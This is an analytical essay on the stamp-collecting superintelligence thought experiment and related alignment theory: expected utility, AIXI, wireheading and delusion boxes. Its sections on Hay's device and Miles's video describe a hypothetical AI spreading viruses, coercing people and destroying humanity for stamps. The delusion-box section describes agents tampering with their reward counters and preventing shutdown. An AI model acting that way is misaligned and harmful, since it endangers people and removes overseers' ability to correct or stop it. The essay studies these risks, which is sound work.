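# The stamp-collecting superintelligence: a thought experiment about an AI that maximizes one quantity

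## The story in outline and the terms it uses

The stamp-collecting superintelligence is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues only one quantity. In it, a stamp collector who is also an AI enthusiast builds a machine to get stamps over the internet. The machine works out which messages would lead to the most stamps, and sends them. Those messages have little to do with buying stamps, and they cause a disaster that nobody intended.

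Nick Hay, a computer scientist who studied at the University of Auckland, wrote the story down in 2007. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile of him, *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, reproduces the core of it. Rob Miles made the story widely known in an eight-minute video for the YouTube channel Computerphile. TheTVDB's catalogue entry for the episode, *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), dates it to 17 June 2015.

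The paperclip maximizer is a similar but better-known thought experiment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Both concern a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In the first, the machine has the arbitrary goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resists any attempt to change that goal. In the second, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example has since become the standard illustration of how an AI could destroy humanity even if its designers were competent and meant no harm, and the wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* presents it this way.

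Bostrom gives the machine a goal and a great deal of power, but no procedure for deciding what to do, so a reader who doubts that anything so clever would do something so stupid has no way to check that doubt. Hay's version includes a procedure, which is the difference that matters for this report. The machine predicts how many stamps each possible series of messages would lead to, then sends the series with the highest predicted count.

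### Choosing by expected utility

Most of the vocabulary for such a procedure comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The simplest one for a stamp collector is the number of stamps, so an outcome with 100 stamps gets the number 100. Bentham and Mill used "utility" for pleasure or happiness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists now typically treat it as a measure of preference. In this sense, a machine can have a utility function over stamps without enjoying them.

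Suppose the machine has two actions open to it. One brings in 100 stamps for certain. The other has a 1% chance of bringing in 10¹⁵ stamps, about 120,000 for every person alive, and otherwise brings in none. To compare the two, the machine needs their expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

Here A is the action, o is each possible outcome in turn, P is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U is the outcome's utility. If every stamp is worth one unit, the safe action scores 1 × 100 = 100. The gamble scores 0.01 × 10¹⁵ + 0.99 × 0 = 10¹³, or ten trillion.

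A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. It takes the gamble even though 99 times in 100 it ends up with nothing. The gamble would still have the higher expected utility at any chance of success above one in ten trillion.

The sizes of the utilities matter here as well as their order. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a pauper, and an extra stamp can likewise be worth less to a maximizer that already has many. Suppose an empty collection scores zero and each tenfold increase in its size adds about one unit. More stamps are still always better, but the certain 100 now scores about 2 and the gamble scores 1% of 15, or 0.15, so the maximizer takes the 100 stamps. Knowing that a maximizer prefers more stamps to fewer is therefore not enough to predict what it will do when the outcomes are uncertain.

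Philosophers mostly discuss expected utility as a theory of how people ought to choose. Economists have also used it to describe how people do choose, but its predictions are wrong in many real situations. In the stamp story, the machine works by maximizing expected utility, so evidence that people choose differently doesn't change what the machine would do.

"Maximizer" also has a weaker sense, which matters for systems that nobody built around an explicit utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, then there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion article on rivals to expected utility theory, lists four conditions. The agent can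 compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, and the other two conditions constrain its preferences between mixtures of gambles. An agent can meet all four without containing the function or calculating with it, whereas Hay's machine does calculate with its utility function and so is a maximizer in the stronger sense.

### World models, planning and goals

The 1% in the example comes from a world model, an internal representation that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from each action. In *The Stamp Collector*, Nate Soares (2015) describes a stamp-collecting robot that builds a world model from its sensory data, uses it to predict what each available action would lead to, and then selects the action with the highest predicted number of stamps. This last step is planning, which means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences.

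"What would follow from an action" is stricter than "what tends to go along with it". Owners of large collections presumably get more auction catalogues than beginners do, so receiving a catalogue is some evidence of a large collection, but ordering one adds no stamps. Decision theorists disagree about which relation belongs in the formula above. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of an outcome conditional on the action, while causal decision theory uses the probability that the outcome would result if the action were taken. In most everyday cases the two agree once the agent has taken account of everything else it knows. Hay's machine simulates the effects of the messages it might send, so it needs a causal model. A system could be good at predicting what usually comes next without having one.

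The arithmetic also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If the machine puts the chance of success at 1% when it is really one in a hundred trillion, the gamble is worth 10 stamps, not 10¹³, and the safe action is better. An agent that multiplies enormous payoffs by small probabilities needs accurate estimates of those probabilities, and the story assumes that the machine's model provides them.

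A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls terminal goals "final goals" and uses tax returns to illustrate instrumental ones. We wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. For the stamp machine, more stamps are the terminal goal. If the best way to get 10¹⁵ stamps involves controlling a printing works, controlling it becomes an instrumental goal. The collector doesn't have to program that goal in, because the machine arrives at it through planning.

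In the same paper Bostrom takes "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine can have a great deal of that skill and still serve a goal that most people would find worthless. Etiene Dalcol (2021), in a thread criticizing Miles's telling of the story, objects to modelling intelligence as an optimization problem. Dalcol considers it a cultural habit to imagine the highest intelligence as finding the single best solution, and traces much of that habit to a European scholarly ideal of absolute rationality and objectivity. This seems fair as a complaint about the word, and Bostrom offers his definition only as a rough one. But it hardly affects the story, because a procedure that sends the highest-scoring messages will send them whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Dalcol also doubts that any system could have a fully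 accurate model of reality, which is a more serious objection because the story relies on a very good model.

### Two meanings of "unbounded"

People who discuss machines of this kind often call them unbounded, and the word can refer to the utility function or to the search.

Unbounded utility has no ceiling, and more stamps always count as better. A utility function can also rise with every extra stamp and still be bounded, if it levels off. Suppose the collector sets a ceiling of 100, so that each stamp counts for one unit up to that point and further stamps count for nothing. The safe action still scores 100, but the gamble now scores 1% of 100, which is 1, so the machine takes the safe action. The gamble would win only if the ceiling were above 10,000.

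If a utility function has no ceiling, some prize is always large enough to outweigh the certain 100 stamps, however small the chance of winning it. This holds even on the flattened scale, where each tenfold increase in stamps adds one unit. But on that scale, a 1% chance has to offer more than about 10²⁰⁰ stamps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A utility function without a ceiling can therefore lead to rather modest choices in practice, if it rises slowly enough and there is too little paper to make the larger prizes.

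Unbounded utility causes trouble for decision theory even when no machine is involved. The oldest case is the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli posed in a letter of 1713. In a version with stamps, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and gives the player 2 stamps if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The first possibility adds ½ × 2 = 1 stamp to the expected value, the second adds ¼ × 4 = 1, and each of the infinitely many later ones also adds 1, so the total grows without limit. A maximizer that values every stamp equally would give up any collection, however large, to play once, even though half of all plays yield only 2 stamps. Some philosophers conclude that utility must have a ceiling. Others would treat very small probabilities as zero, which would resolve the paradox but barely affect the 1% gamble.

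In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009), Peter de Blanc considered an agent whose world model gives some weight to every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express. He proved that if the agent's utility is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, under a few assumptions, one of which he concedes may not be plausible. The agent then can't pick the policy with the highest expected utility, because there are no values to compare. Taken literally, this means that a stamp collector with this kind of world model would not take over the world, since its rule would fail to select any action. The thought experiment works if the number of stamps stays below a fixed limit in every future that the model considers. The amount of matter within reach could set that limit, provided the model treats it as certain.

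Unlimited search means considering every possible action, with no limit on computation or on what kinds of action count. For example, there are roughly 10³⁰¹ different 1,000-bit messages, each about 125 characters of plain text. The machine in the story compares all of them and the longer ones too, which no physical computer could do.

Researchers still have a reason to think about impossible computers. *Unbounded analysis*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, argues that anyone who cannot state a program that would solve a problem with infinite computing power is still confused about what solving it involves. For example, a programmer who has never thought of searching through a tree of possible moves will not get a chess program by buying a faster machine. The entry also notes that the term "unbounded agent" is used in more than one way.

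An agent can have either property without the other. A machine with unbounded utility that searches only among bids in online auctions never considers the gamble on 10¹⁵ stamps, so it takes the 100. A machine with utility capped at 100 stamps and an unlimited search finds the gamble and rejects it, but it also compares every possible way of getting 100 stamps, including ways that would never occur to a collector. The cap removes one reason for extreme actions but leaves all of those actions available. Later arguments about how to repair the machine, and about whether any existing system is like it, depend on which kind of unboundedness is meant.

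The thought experiment raises three questions. If we grant the design, what follows from it? What does the design assume about prediction and planning? And do language models resemble the design, especially when developers run them in a loop with tools so that their outputs act on the world? Language models are neural networks that learn first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve tasks.

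## 2007: Nick Hay's stamp collecting device

Hay published *The Stamp Collecting Device* on the blog of the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Lifeboat Foundation reprints the design, which has four steps:

1. The device runs for one year, during which it sends and receives packets over the internet.
2. It contains a model of the universe. The model captures how likely each state of the world is, predicts the packets that will arrive, and simulates the effects of packets the device might send.
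3. For every possible sequence of packets, the model works out the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected in it.
4. The device sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

A packet is a small block of data. Computers split whatever they send over the internet, such as an email or a web page, into packets, and the network carries each one separately. *The Internet as System and Spirit* (2008) explains that every packet has a label with a numerical address, which directs it to its destination. Roger Clarke, a consultant who writes about information technology, compares the network to a postal service that sometimes loses the mail. The recipient tells the sender which packets are missing, and the sender resends them.

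An auction bid, a begging letter and a computer virus are all sent as packets, so the third step covers all of them. Hay gives the device no list of permitted actions and no separate category for buying stamps. In his story, the device infects the internet to collect stamps. Hay then imagines a reader who finds this stupid and asks whether the device wouldn't realize that the collector had something else in mind, and whether 170,000 stamps aren't enough. The device doesn't stop at 170,000, and by the end of the story stamps fill the world.

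### The rule as a formula

The device's choice can be written in one line:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | a) × stamps(s)

Here a is one complete sequence of packets for the year, and s is a possible state of the whole world at the end of the year. P(s | a) is the model's probability of that state if the device sends that sequence, and stamps(s) is the number of stamps collected in it. The sign Σ adds up the products for all possible final states, which gives the sequence's expected number of stamps. Argmax picks the sequence with the highest expected number, called a*. This is the expected-utility rule with packet sequences as the actions and the stamp count as the utility function. Hay's third step includes only one final state for each sequence, which is the special case where the model assigns that state a probability of 1.

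Suppose the device has only three sequences to compare, with these invented probabilities:

| Sequence | Possible results after a year | Expected stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Bids in online auctions | 90%: 1,000 stamps; 10%: 200 stamps | 920 |
| Letters asking collectors everywhere for spare stamps | 50%: 300,000 stamps; 50%: 40,000 stamps | 170,000 |
| A virus that makes other people's computers order stamps | 2%: 100 million stamps; 98%: none | 2,000,000 |

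The device sends the virus because it would bring in two million stamps on average, while the letters would bring in 170,000. In 98 cases out of 100, the owners of the computers notice, the banks cancel the orders and the collector goes to prison without any stamps. The model may predict all of this in detail, but prison affects the device's choice only if it changes the number of stamps. The device would choose the letters only if the virus's chance of success were below 0.17%.

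A designer who wanted the device to avoid prison would have to include prison in the utility function. In the talk *Optimal Agents*, Hay (2005) gave an example of a utility function that penalizes a bad outcome, for a robot that looks for pets. A turtle is worth 10, a cat 5, nothing 0 and a spider −10. One action finds a turtle with probability 0.6 and a spider with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 6 − 4 = 2. The other finds a cat with probability 0.8, nothing with probability 0.15 and a spider with probability 0.05, so its expected utility is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The robot takes the second action, even though a turtle is worth the most, because the first carries a higher risk of a spider. The stamp-collecting device has no negative values in its utility function, because it only counts stamps, so a disaster that yields no stamps scores the same as an uneventful year without stamps.

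### Replies the device can't use

Hay's device receives packets as well as sending them, but its last two steps compare complete sequences of output. Under a literal reading, the device chooses every packet for the year in advance, so a surprising reply would not change what it sends. A policy is more flexible because it specifies what to send next for every possible history of replies. Hay had defined agents this way in 2005, so he probably simplified the device to keep the story short.

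The difference between a policy and a fixed sequence matters even for opening a web page. Under the rules that most websites used in 2007, the server answers the first packet with an arbitrary 32-bit number, which the caller has to acknowledge before any data can flow. A policy can use the number it receives to send the right acknowledgement, but a fixed sequence has to contain that acknowledgement already. If the model can't predict the number, a single guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. The device would therefore struggle even to place a bid. It also couldn't respond when a recipient asked for missing packets, although it could send spare copies in advance.

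No fixed sequence can do better than the best policy, since a policy can ignore the replies and send any fixed sequence. The best fixed sequence does equally well if the model predicts every reply with certainty, because the device then learns nothing from reading them.

In the 2005 talk, Hay showed that finding the best policy amounts to evaluating an enormous tree, with a branch for every output the agent might send and every input it might get back. The calculation starts at the ends of the tree, where each complete exchange has an expected utility. Working backwards, the agent averages these utilities over the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities, and then chooses the output with the highest average. It repeats these two steps until it reaches its first move. Hay said such an agent "plans its entire life before its first action", though the plan covers every possible series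 of replies.

A simpler repair would be to keep the search for fixed sequences and run it again after each reply. This would help, but the device might still never open the web page. The search evaluates the first packet as if the device will have to guess the number later, so it rates the whole attempt as almost worthless.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that learns its model

In the story, the device starts with a ready-made model. AIXI, by contrast, is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that has to learn its model. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out AIXI at length in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2004), and it was the main application of the theory in Hay's thesis, *Optimal agents* (2005), which treats AI as the study of agents that achieve what we want.

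AIXI extends Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. The method considers every computer program that would have produced the data so far, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose only two programs fit the data, one 10 bits long and the other 13, and they predict different next symbols. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so its prediction gets a probability of 8/9. When the symbol arrives, the method discards the program whose prediction was wrong. AIXI's programs also take the agent's own outputs as input, which makes each program a hypothesis about how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions.

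The two designs also maximize different things. Part of AIXI's input is a number called the reward, and AIXI chooses its outputs to maximize the expected total reward. Hay's device counts stamps in the world, whether or not any signal about them reaches it. If the collector rewarded an AIXI agent through an automatic stamp counter, the agent might get the most reward by tampering with the counter, a behavior researchers call wireheading.

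Rewards are easier to work with, as Hay explained in the talk, because the agent receives each one as input. It can therefore test its reward predictions at every step and learn from its errors. It generally can't test predictions about the state of the world this way unless it can observe that state directly. AIXI can treat its surroundings as a black box and predict only what comes out, but the stamp device needs a model of what is inside the box and a way to identify the stamps in it.

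Hay nevertheless argued against agents that maximize reward. People don't build a machine to get it a high score, so even a version of AIXI that knows its surroundings perfectly fails when judged by whether it achieves what they want. The score is useful only if something dependable, such as human control, ties it to what people care about. Where that tie is imperfect, Hay expected a "genie problem", in which you get what you wish for.

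The stamp device's utility function refers to the stamps themselves, not to a reward signal, and the result is still a catastrophe because the goal itself is wrong. Hay had already pointed out in 2005 that we don't know what we want well enough to write it into a program. He suggested designing agents that learn people's utility function, but regarded that as an unsolved problem.

De Blanc proved that expected utilities can be undefined for agents that give some weight to every computable hypothesis, as AIXI does. AIXI avoids this problem because Hutter keeps each reward within a fixed range. An agent that learned the same way but had the device's goal, with no upper limit on the stamps it counted, could have undefined expected utilities.

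### The cost of comparing everything

A packet on an ordinary network can hold up to 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so a packet of that size has 2^12,000 possible contents, or about 10^3,612. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom had tested 10^24 packets a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 10^122 packets, a negligible fraction of the total.

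The search grows with each packet added. A device that sent one full packet a second for a year would send about 31.5 million packets, and the number of possible sequences would have about 114 billion digits.

There are even more policies. Suppose an agent sends one bit and gets one bit back, ten times over. It can choose from only 2^10 = 1,024 fixed sequences, but about 10^308 policies, because a policy specifies an output for every possible history of replies. With Hay's tree, the agent doesn't have to list every policy, because it can work out the best output for each history separately. Even so, the tree for this short exchange has over a million end points.

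These numbers are finite, whereas no computer of any size could calculate AIXI's choices exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce the required output.

Hay idealized the device deliberately. In the talk he argued that if we can't solve AI without constraints, we can't solve it at all. The Alignment Forum gives much the same reason for studying impossible computers.

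Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had objected to this kind of starting point. They argued that no real system can be perfectly rational, and that relying on perfect rationality had opened a wide gap between theory and practice in AI. Their alternative, bounded optimality, is to find the best program that a particular machine can run in a particular environment. Hay later moved closer to this approach. According to The Org's *Nick Hay*, he earned his doctorate under Stuart Russell and studied how an agent can learn to control its own computations.

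### What the design gets for free

The device in the story has a correct model of the universe, a definition of "stamp" and unlimited computation, none of which anyone could supply in full. The story's conclusions are that the device values only stamps, that no number of stamps is enough for it, and that it destroys the world. Weakening the assumptions mostly affects the last conclusion.

With a flawed model, the device still ranks sequences by their predicted stamps, but it may not get the number predicted, and the search makes this worse. Suppose a thousand sequences would each bring in 100 stamps, and the model's estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The device will choose the sequence with the highest estimate, which will be around 132, and get 100 stamps. With a million such sequences, the highest estimate rises to around 149, but the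 device still gets 100. Decision analysts use the term "optimizer's curse" for this effect, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be an overestimated one.

A device that searched every possible sequence with a poor model might therefore spend the year sending gibberish that the model wrongly predicts will yield many stamps. That would be harmless, but other errors wouldn't be. The model could be right about how to spread a virus and wrong only about how many stamps would follow, and the device would then spread the virus without getting the stamps.

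The ending depends more than it might seem on how "stamp" is defined. In the 2005 talk, Hay described an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent observes and controls parts of the grid, and acts to maximize the number of gliders, small patterns that travel across it. This agent is a simpler version of the stamp device, but its goal is easier to specify because a glider has an exact definition in terms of cells, and nobody has written one for a stamp in terms of atoms.

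If the collector counts only stamps that a post office issued before 2007, the supply can't grow, so the device has no reason to turn anything else into stamps. It would try to bring every existing stamp into the collection, by theft if that worked best. If any small printed rectangle with gum on the back counts, the device has a reason to print as many as it can, and the world fills with rectangles that no collector would want. Under either definition, the device gives no weight to the people in its way.

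Hay's device counts stamps once, at the end of the year, so the world could collapse the next morning without lowering its score. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* instead describes a machine that multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. That machine has a reason to protect its paperclips and to build factories whose benefits take centuries to arrive. For the stamp device, a plan that takes longer than a year scores only the stamps it has produced by then.

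Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer with limited computation illustrates the same key ideas. He requires only that, when the machine has evaluated two actions, it prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. This seems right about the machine's preferences, but for a catastrophe, the machine also has to come up with the catastrophic action. Unlimited search guarantees that it will, if such an action exists. Hay's design doesn't specify where a device with limited computation would start its search.

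If the device tried packets at random, it would find almost nothing but noise. If it tried only variations on ordinary orders to stamp dealers, it would behave like a customer who wants a great many stamps. A search good enough to discover new viruses could make it nearly as dangerous as the original device. So for any machine that someone could build, how it generates options matters as much as how it ranks them.

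The ending also depends on a fact outside the device's design, which is that some sequence of packets would fill the world with stamps within a year. Perfect prediction and unlimited computation would let the device find such a sequence, but they don't guarantee that one exists. If factories, paper supplies and human resistance kept every possible plan below a billion stamps, the device would choose the plan that produced the most. It would still steal and destroy property if that produced more stamps, but the world would survive.

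### Why Hay rejects the comparison with people

Hay answers his imaginary reader by pointing to the design. We know every step the device takes, and none of them involves asking whether the collector would approve, whether some other goal would be better, or whether it has enough. In the Lifeboat Foundation's text, he concludes that the device "doesn't think at all" and that analogy with humans is a poor way to understand it.

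A correct model of the universe includes the collector, so the device would predict the collector's horror as the stamps pile up. But the third step takes only the number of stamps from each predicted future, and the horror doesn't change that number. A person who foresaw the same thing would probably stop, because most people care what others think of them and don't want to do harm. A person who collects stamps also wants sleep, friends and a clean criminal record, and even an obsessive collector gets tired. The device has none of these other motives.

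"It doesn't think at all" is an odd description of a machine that simulates every possible future, because many people would call that thinking. Hay needs only the narrower claim that none of this computation evaluates the goal.

His description also depends on unlimited computation. The device doesn't need to ask itself questions because it checks every sequence. A device with limited computation would have to decide which sequences to examine more closely and when to stop searching, the kind of problem Hay later studied for his doctorate. It would, in some sense, need to ask itself questions, but they would be about where to find more stamps. A designer would have to add something to make it ask whether more stamps were worth having.

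Hay can be so sure of his answers because he wrote the whole procedure himself. Programmers write the training procedure for a neural network, but the training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody can tell whether an analogy with people holds just by reading those numbers as a list of steps.

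## 2015: the Computerphile video and the question of what the device wants

Hay's story ends with a warning against trying to understand the device by analogy with people. Rob Miles's 2015 video *Deadly Truth of General AI?* centers on the same warning. According to TheTVDB, the video is about the danger of assuming that general AI will be the same as human intelligence, which Miles explains with the example of a "deadly stamp collector".

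"General" refers to the range of problems and surroundings a system can deal with. Miles explained the idea in *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. DeepMind's program AlphaGo plays Go far better than any person, but it deals only with the board, so its opponents can lose only a game. If a general system's goal conflicts with its owner's, it can plan around the owner's attempt to switch it off, much as AlphaGo plans around an opponent's move.

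The video also points out that the goal of collecting stamps, though it sounds harmless, places no limit on how the machine gets them. A person who asked for help collecting stamps would expect the help to be harmless.

### From eBay to atoms

As Dalcol retells the video, the machine could get 20 stamps by outbidding someone on eBay, but it is clever enough to find better methods. In Miles's scenario, it takes over other people's machines to produce stamps. In the end, it wipes out humanity and turns the atoms of human bodies into more stamps.

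This order is for the viewer's benefit. A machine that compares every option before acting has no reason to start small, unless an early purchase helps a later plan. It would start the best plan at once, so in Dalcol's summary the disaster begins as soon as somebody turns the machine on.

To buy 20 stamps, the machine needs only an account, some money, a delivery address and a rough prediction of what other bidders will pay. By 2015, many people already used programs that placed bids in the last seconds of an auction.

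To take over printing equipment, the machine has to find a flaw in the equipment's control software and know which commands will produce stamps. Human attackers had already done something comparable with the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed. Building the worm took a skilled team, and it targeted one kind of equipment.

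Keeping the presses running would be harder than the break-in. People have to load the paper and post the stamps to the collector, and the owners of the presses have every reason to unplug them. To keep many factories running in those conditions, the machine would have to deceive or coerce thousands of people at once, and at roughly this point the abilities in the story go from plausible to superhuman.

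Nobody knows how to do the last step. The machine would need a process for turning bodies into paper and the equipment to run it on whole populations, and it would have to defeat everyone who resisted. A 70 kg adult contains around 13 kg of carbon. Paper is mostly cellulose, which is 44% carbon by weight, so that is enough carbon for about 29 kg of cellulose, or some 400,000 stamps weighing 0.07 grams each.

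People are a poor source of carbon. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth*, estimated that plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of it and humans about 0.06 billion, which is 7,500 times less. A machine that needed raw material would do better to start with forests and crops, and most people might starve before it had any use for their bodies. The danger therefore doesn't depend on the story's most memorable image, people being turned into stamps. The machine would still use the bodies eventually, because they would yield a few more stamps.

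Miles seems to share some of this unease about details. On Clearer Thinking he said he was reluctant to describe what such a system would do, because any strategy he picked would probably not be the best one. This is a fair reply to someone who finds a flaw in the plan to recycle people, but it doesn't do much to answer someone who doubts that any plan on that scale would work, since Miles's ending, like Hay's, requires at least one to work.

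TheTVDB's *AI Self Improvement* (2020) lists a ten-minute follow-up, released by Computerphile on 24 July 2015, about where such a capable machine would come from. The video starts from the possibility that people can't create anything as powerful as the stamp collector, then turns to an AI that is better than people at designing AI. The stamp story doesn't depend on whether this argument succeeds.

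Miles kept Hay's central idea but changed the emphasis. Hay leaves the reader to imagine what happens to people in the text the Lifeboat Foundation reprints, but in Dalcol's retelling of the video, killing them is part of the device's plan. Hay's name also disappeared as the story spread. Dalcol presents it as a story Miles described, and TheTVDB's entry for the video doesn't mention an earlier version.

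### Sugar and stamps

Dalcol agrees that the machine would be dangerous but rejects the suggestion that this is because it isn't human. Dalcol argues that people already did something similar under colonialism, when they committed several genocides "to maximize sugar". Giving the machine a human-like way of making decisions would therefore raise the question of which human it should resemble.

The history does count against a loose version of Miles's lesson, that people would never do what the machine does. People have treated others as material or as obstacles for the sake of a commodity that sounds as harmless as stamps. This history also supports the point that a harmless-sounding goal doesn't limit the means used to reach it.

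The comparison is weaker if it means that the machine would be exactly like those people. Planters wanted sugar to sell, so they needed customers, and they wanted the money for other things. Enslaved people revolted, other people campaigned against slavery, and governments eventually abolished it. A machine whose only goal is to collect stamps needs no customers, and no argument about cruelty could change that goal. Whether anyone could resist it depends on how capable it is, which is part of the story's premise.

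Dalcol also argues from Kurt Gödel's proofs that a general AI would have to give up correctness, completeness or decidability, and would probably end up human-like and subjective. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and a mechanical way of checking proofs can't prove every truth about numbers. A machine doesn't need to prove every such truth to estimate how many stamps a bid will bring in. It would have gaps in its knowledge, but the theorems don't imply that these would resemble human ones.

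### The stamps or the counter

Soares published *The Stamp Collector* on his blog on 26 April 2015, seven weeks before the video appeared. Dalcol and Miles disagree about how much the machine resembles a person, but both assume it wants stamps. Soares's essay is about whether it can want them. He thought of the story during a conversation with someone who claimed to care about other people's freedom only because it gave him a pleasant feeling.

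In the essay, some philosophers find a robot that always picks whatever leads to the most stamps in its inventory. It ignores dice and bottle caps unless it can soon trade them for stamps. Then they learn that the robot is running a program that gets information about the world only through a few sensors. One of them decides that, because the stamps are outside the robot's head, it must be maximizing a stamp counter inside its head instead.

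Soares replies that the program has no more direct access to the counter than to the stamps. The counter is a physical part of the computer, and the program can only affect it, like the inventory, by taking an action. The philosopher's theory also doesn't explain how the robot chooses, since it only replaces "it chooses more stamps" with "it chooses a higher counter". Soares's own explanation is that the program ranks actions by how many stamps it predicts each will produce.

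The two theories lead to different answers when somebody offers to change the counter. Suppose the robot owns 50 stamps and the counter reads 50, but the counter can display numbers up to 999,999.

| Offer | Stamps afterwards | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One real stamp | 51 | 51 |
| Ten added to the counter | 50 | 60 |
| Counter set to its maximum | 50 | 999,999 |

A robot that ranks actions by predicted stamps takes the real stamp, because it would then have 51 stamps instead of 50, while a robot that ranks them by the predicted counter reading chooses to have the counter set to its maximum. In Soares's story, the robot takes the stamp every time, however large a change to the counter it could choose instead.

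The philosophers then suggest that the robot must have raised some other internal quantity by refusing the offer. They call this quantity "stampyness", and when that explanation has problems, they add "micro-stampyness". A theory that can add a new hidden counter after each failed prediction will fit anything the robot does, so it doesn't help predict the robot's next choice. Soares accepts that somebody could build a robot that maximizes its counter, but he denies that every robot with a counter must do so.

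Soares uses the robot to make a point about people. The same philosophers say that a mother who jumps in front of a car to save her child must have expected more pleasure from jumping. Soares thinks that people can care about the child, and not only about a feeling in their own heads. The robot is a useful example because we can read its program to see what it is trying to do, while nobody can inspect the mother's motives so directly.

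The case is harder than the table suggests if the robot works out what it owns each morning by reading the counter. If someone adds ten to the counter, the robot will believe tomorrow that it has 60 stamps. A robot that ranks actions by what it expects to believe later would accept the change. Soares's robot can predict the same false belief and still refuse, because it ranks actions by how many stamps it would really have, and accepting would leave it with 50 when it could have 51.

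The same reasoning applies to changing the goal itself. Panasenco's *Paperclip Maximizer vs Stamp Collector* repeats an example from Miles about a pill that would make murdering your children your only source of happiness, but would give you unlimited happiness once you had done it. Most people would refuse the pill because they judge it by what they care about now. A stamp collector would likewise refuse to become a bottle-cap collector, even with a million bottle caps in the next room, because it currently counts only stamps and the change would bring in none.

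Soares's robot is very sure of what it is collecting. It turns down several offers to raise its counter instead, including one computed from Graham's number, which is too large to write out in digits. Suppose instead that the robot had to learn its goal from experience, and that it gave probability p to the goal being to raise the counter. A real stamp would be worth 1 whichever goal was right, since it raises both the number of stamps and the counter. Adding ten to the counter would be worth 10p, so the robot would choose that over a stamp if p were above 10%. Setting the counter to 999,999 would be worth 999,949p, so the robot would choose that if p were above about one in a million. If the counter had no maximum, the robot would accept a large enough offer however small p was, just as a large enough prize can always tempt a maximizer with unbounded utility.

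This doubt would be hard to remove by training. On an ordinary day, the counter goes up by one whenever a stamp arrives. A thousand days like that fit both ideas equally well, so neither the robot nor its designer could tell from the record which goal it had learned. Soares avoids the problem by describing a finished program, without explaining how to build one whose goal reliably refers to the stamps.

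### Agents that can falsify what they see

Researchers had already studied wireheading of this kind. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes agents like AIXI that have access to a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and its surroundings. The agent can program the box to replace its observations with anything it likes. A stamp-collecting agent could use it to see a full album whether or not it had collected any stamps.

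Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that maximizes reward would use the box to give itself the highest reward. An agent whose goal was a particular observation would use the box to produce that observation. An agent that tried to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that sought knowledge about its surroundings would have no use for the box, since it could return nothing that the agent didn't already know.

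Suppose a stamp counter gives an agent up to 1 unit of reward a day. Honest collecting yields 0.3 a day on average, or about 110 in a year. If the agent sets up the box instead, it gets no reward for ten days and then 1 a day for the remaining 355. The box yields more than three times as much reward without bringing in any stamps.

An agent of this kind can still be dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the collector notices the empty albums and switches the agent off just as the box starts working. That risk lowers the agent's expected total by 20% of 355, or 71 units, so the agent has a good reason to prevent the shutdown. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the reward-maximizing agent behaves like one whose only task is to survive. It needs electricity and a box that nobody interferes with, but it doesn't need printing presses.

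All of these agents judge their success by what they have received or observed. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2012) instead proposed an agent that first infers a model of its surroundings from its observations, then calculates utility from the model. If the model includes the delusion box, the agent predicts that the box would show it stamps that don't exist, and those stamps add nothing to the total. This is close to Soares's answer, but Hibbard's agent also has to learn the model.

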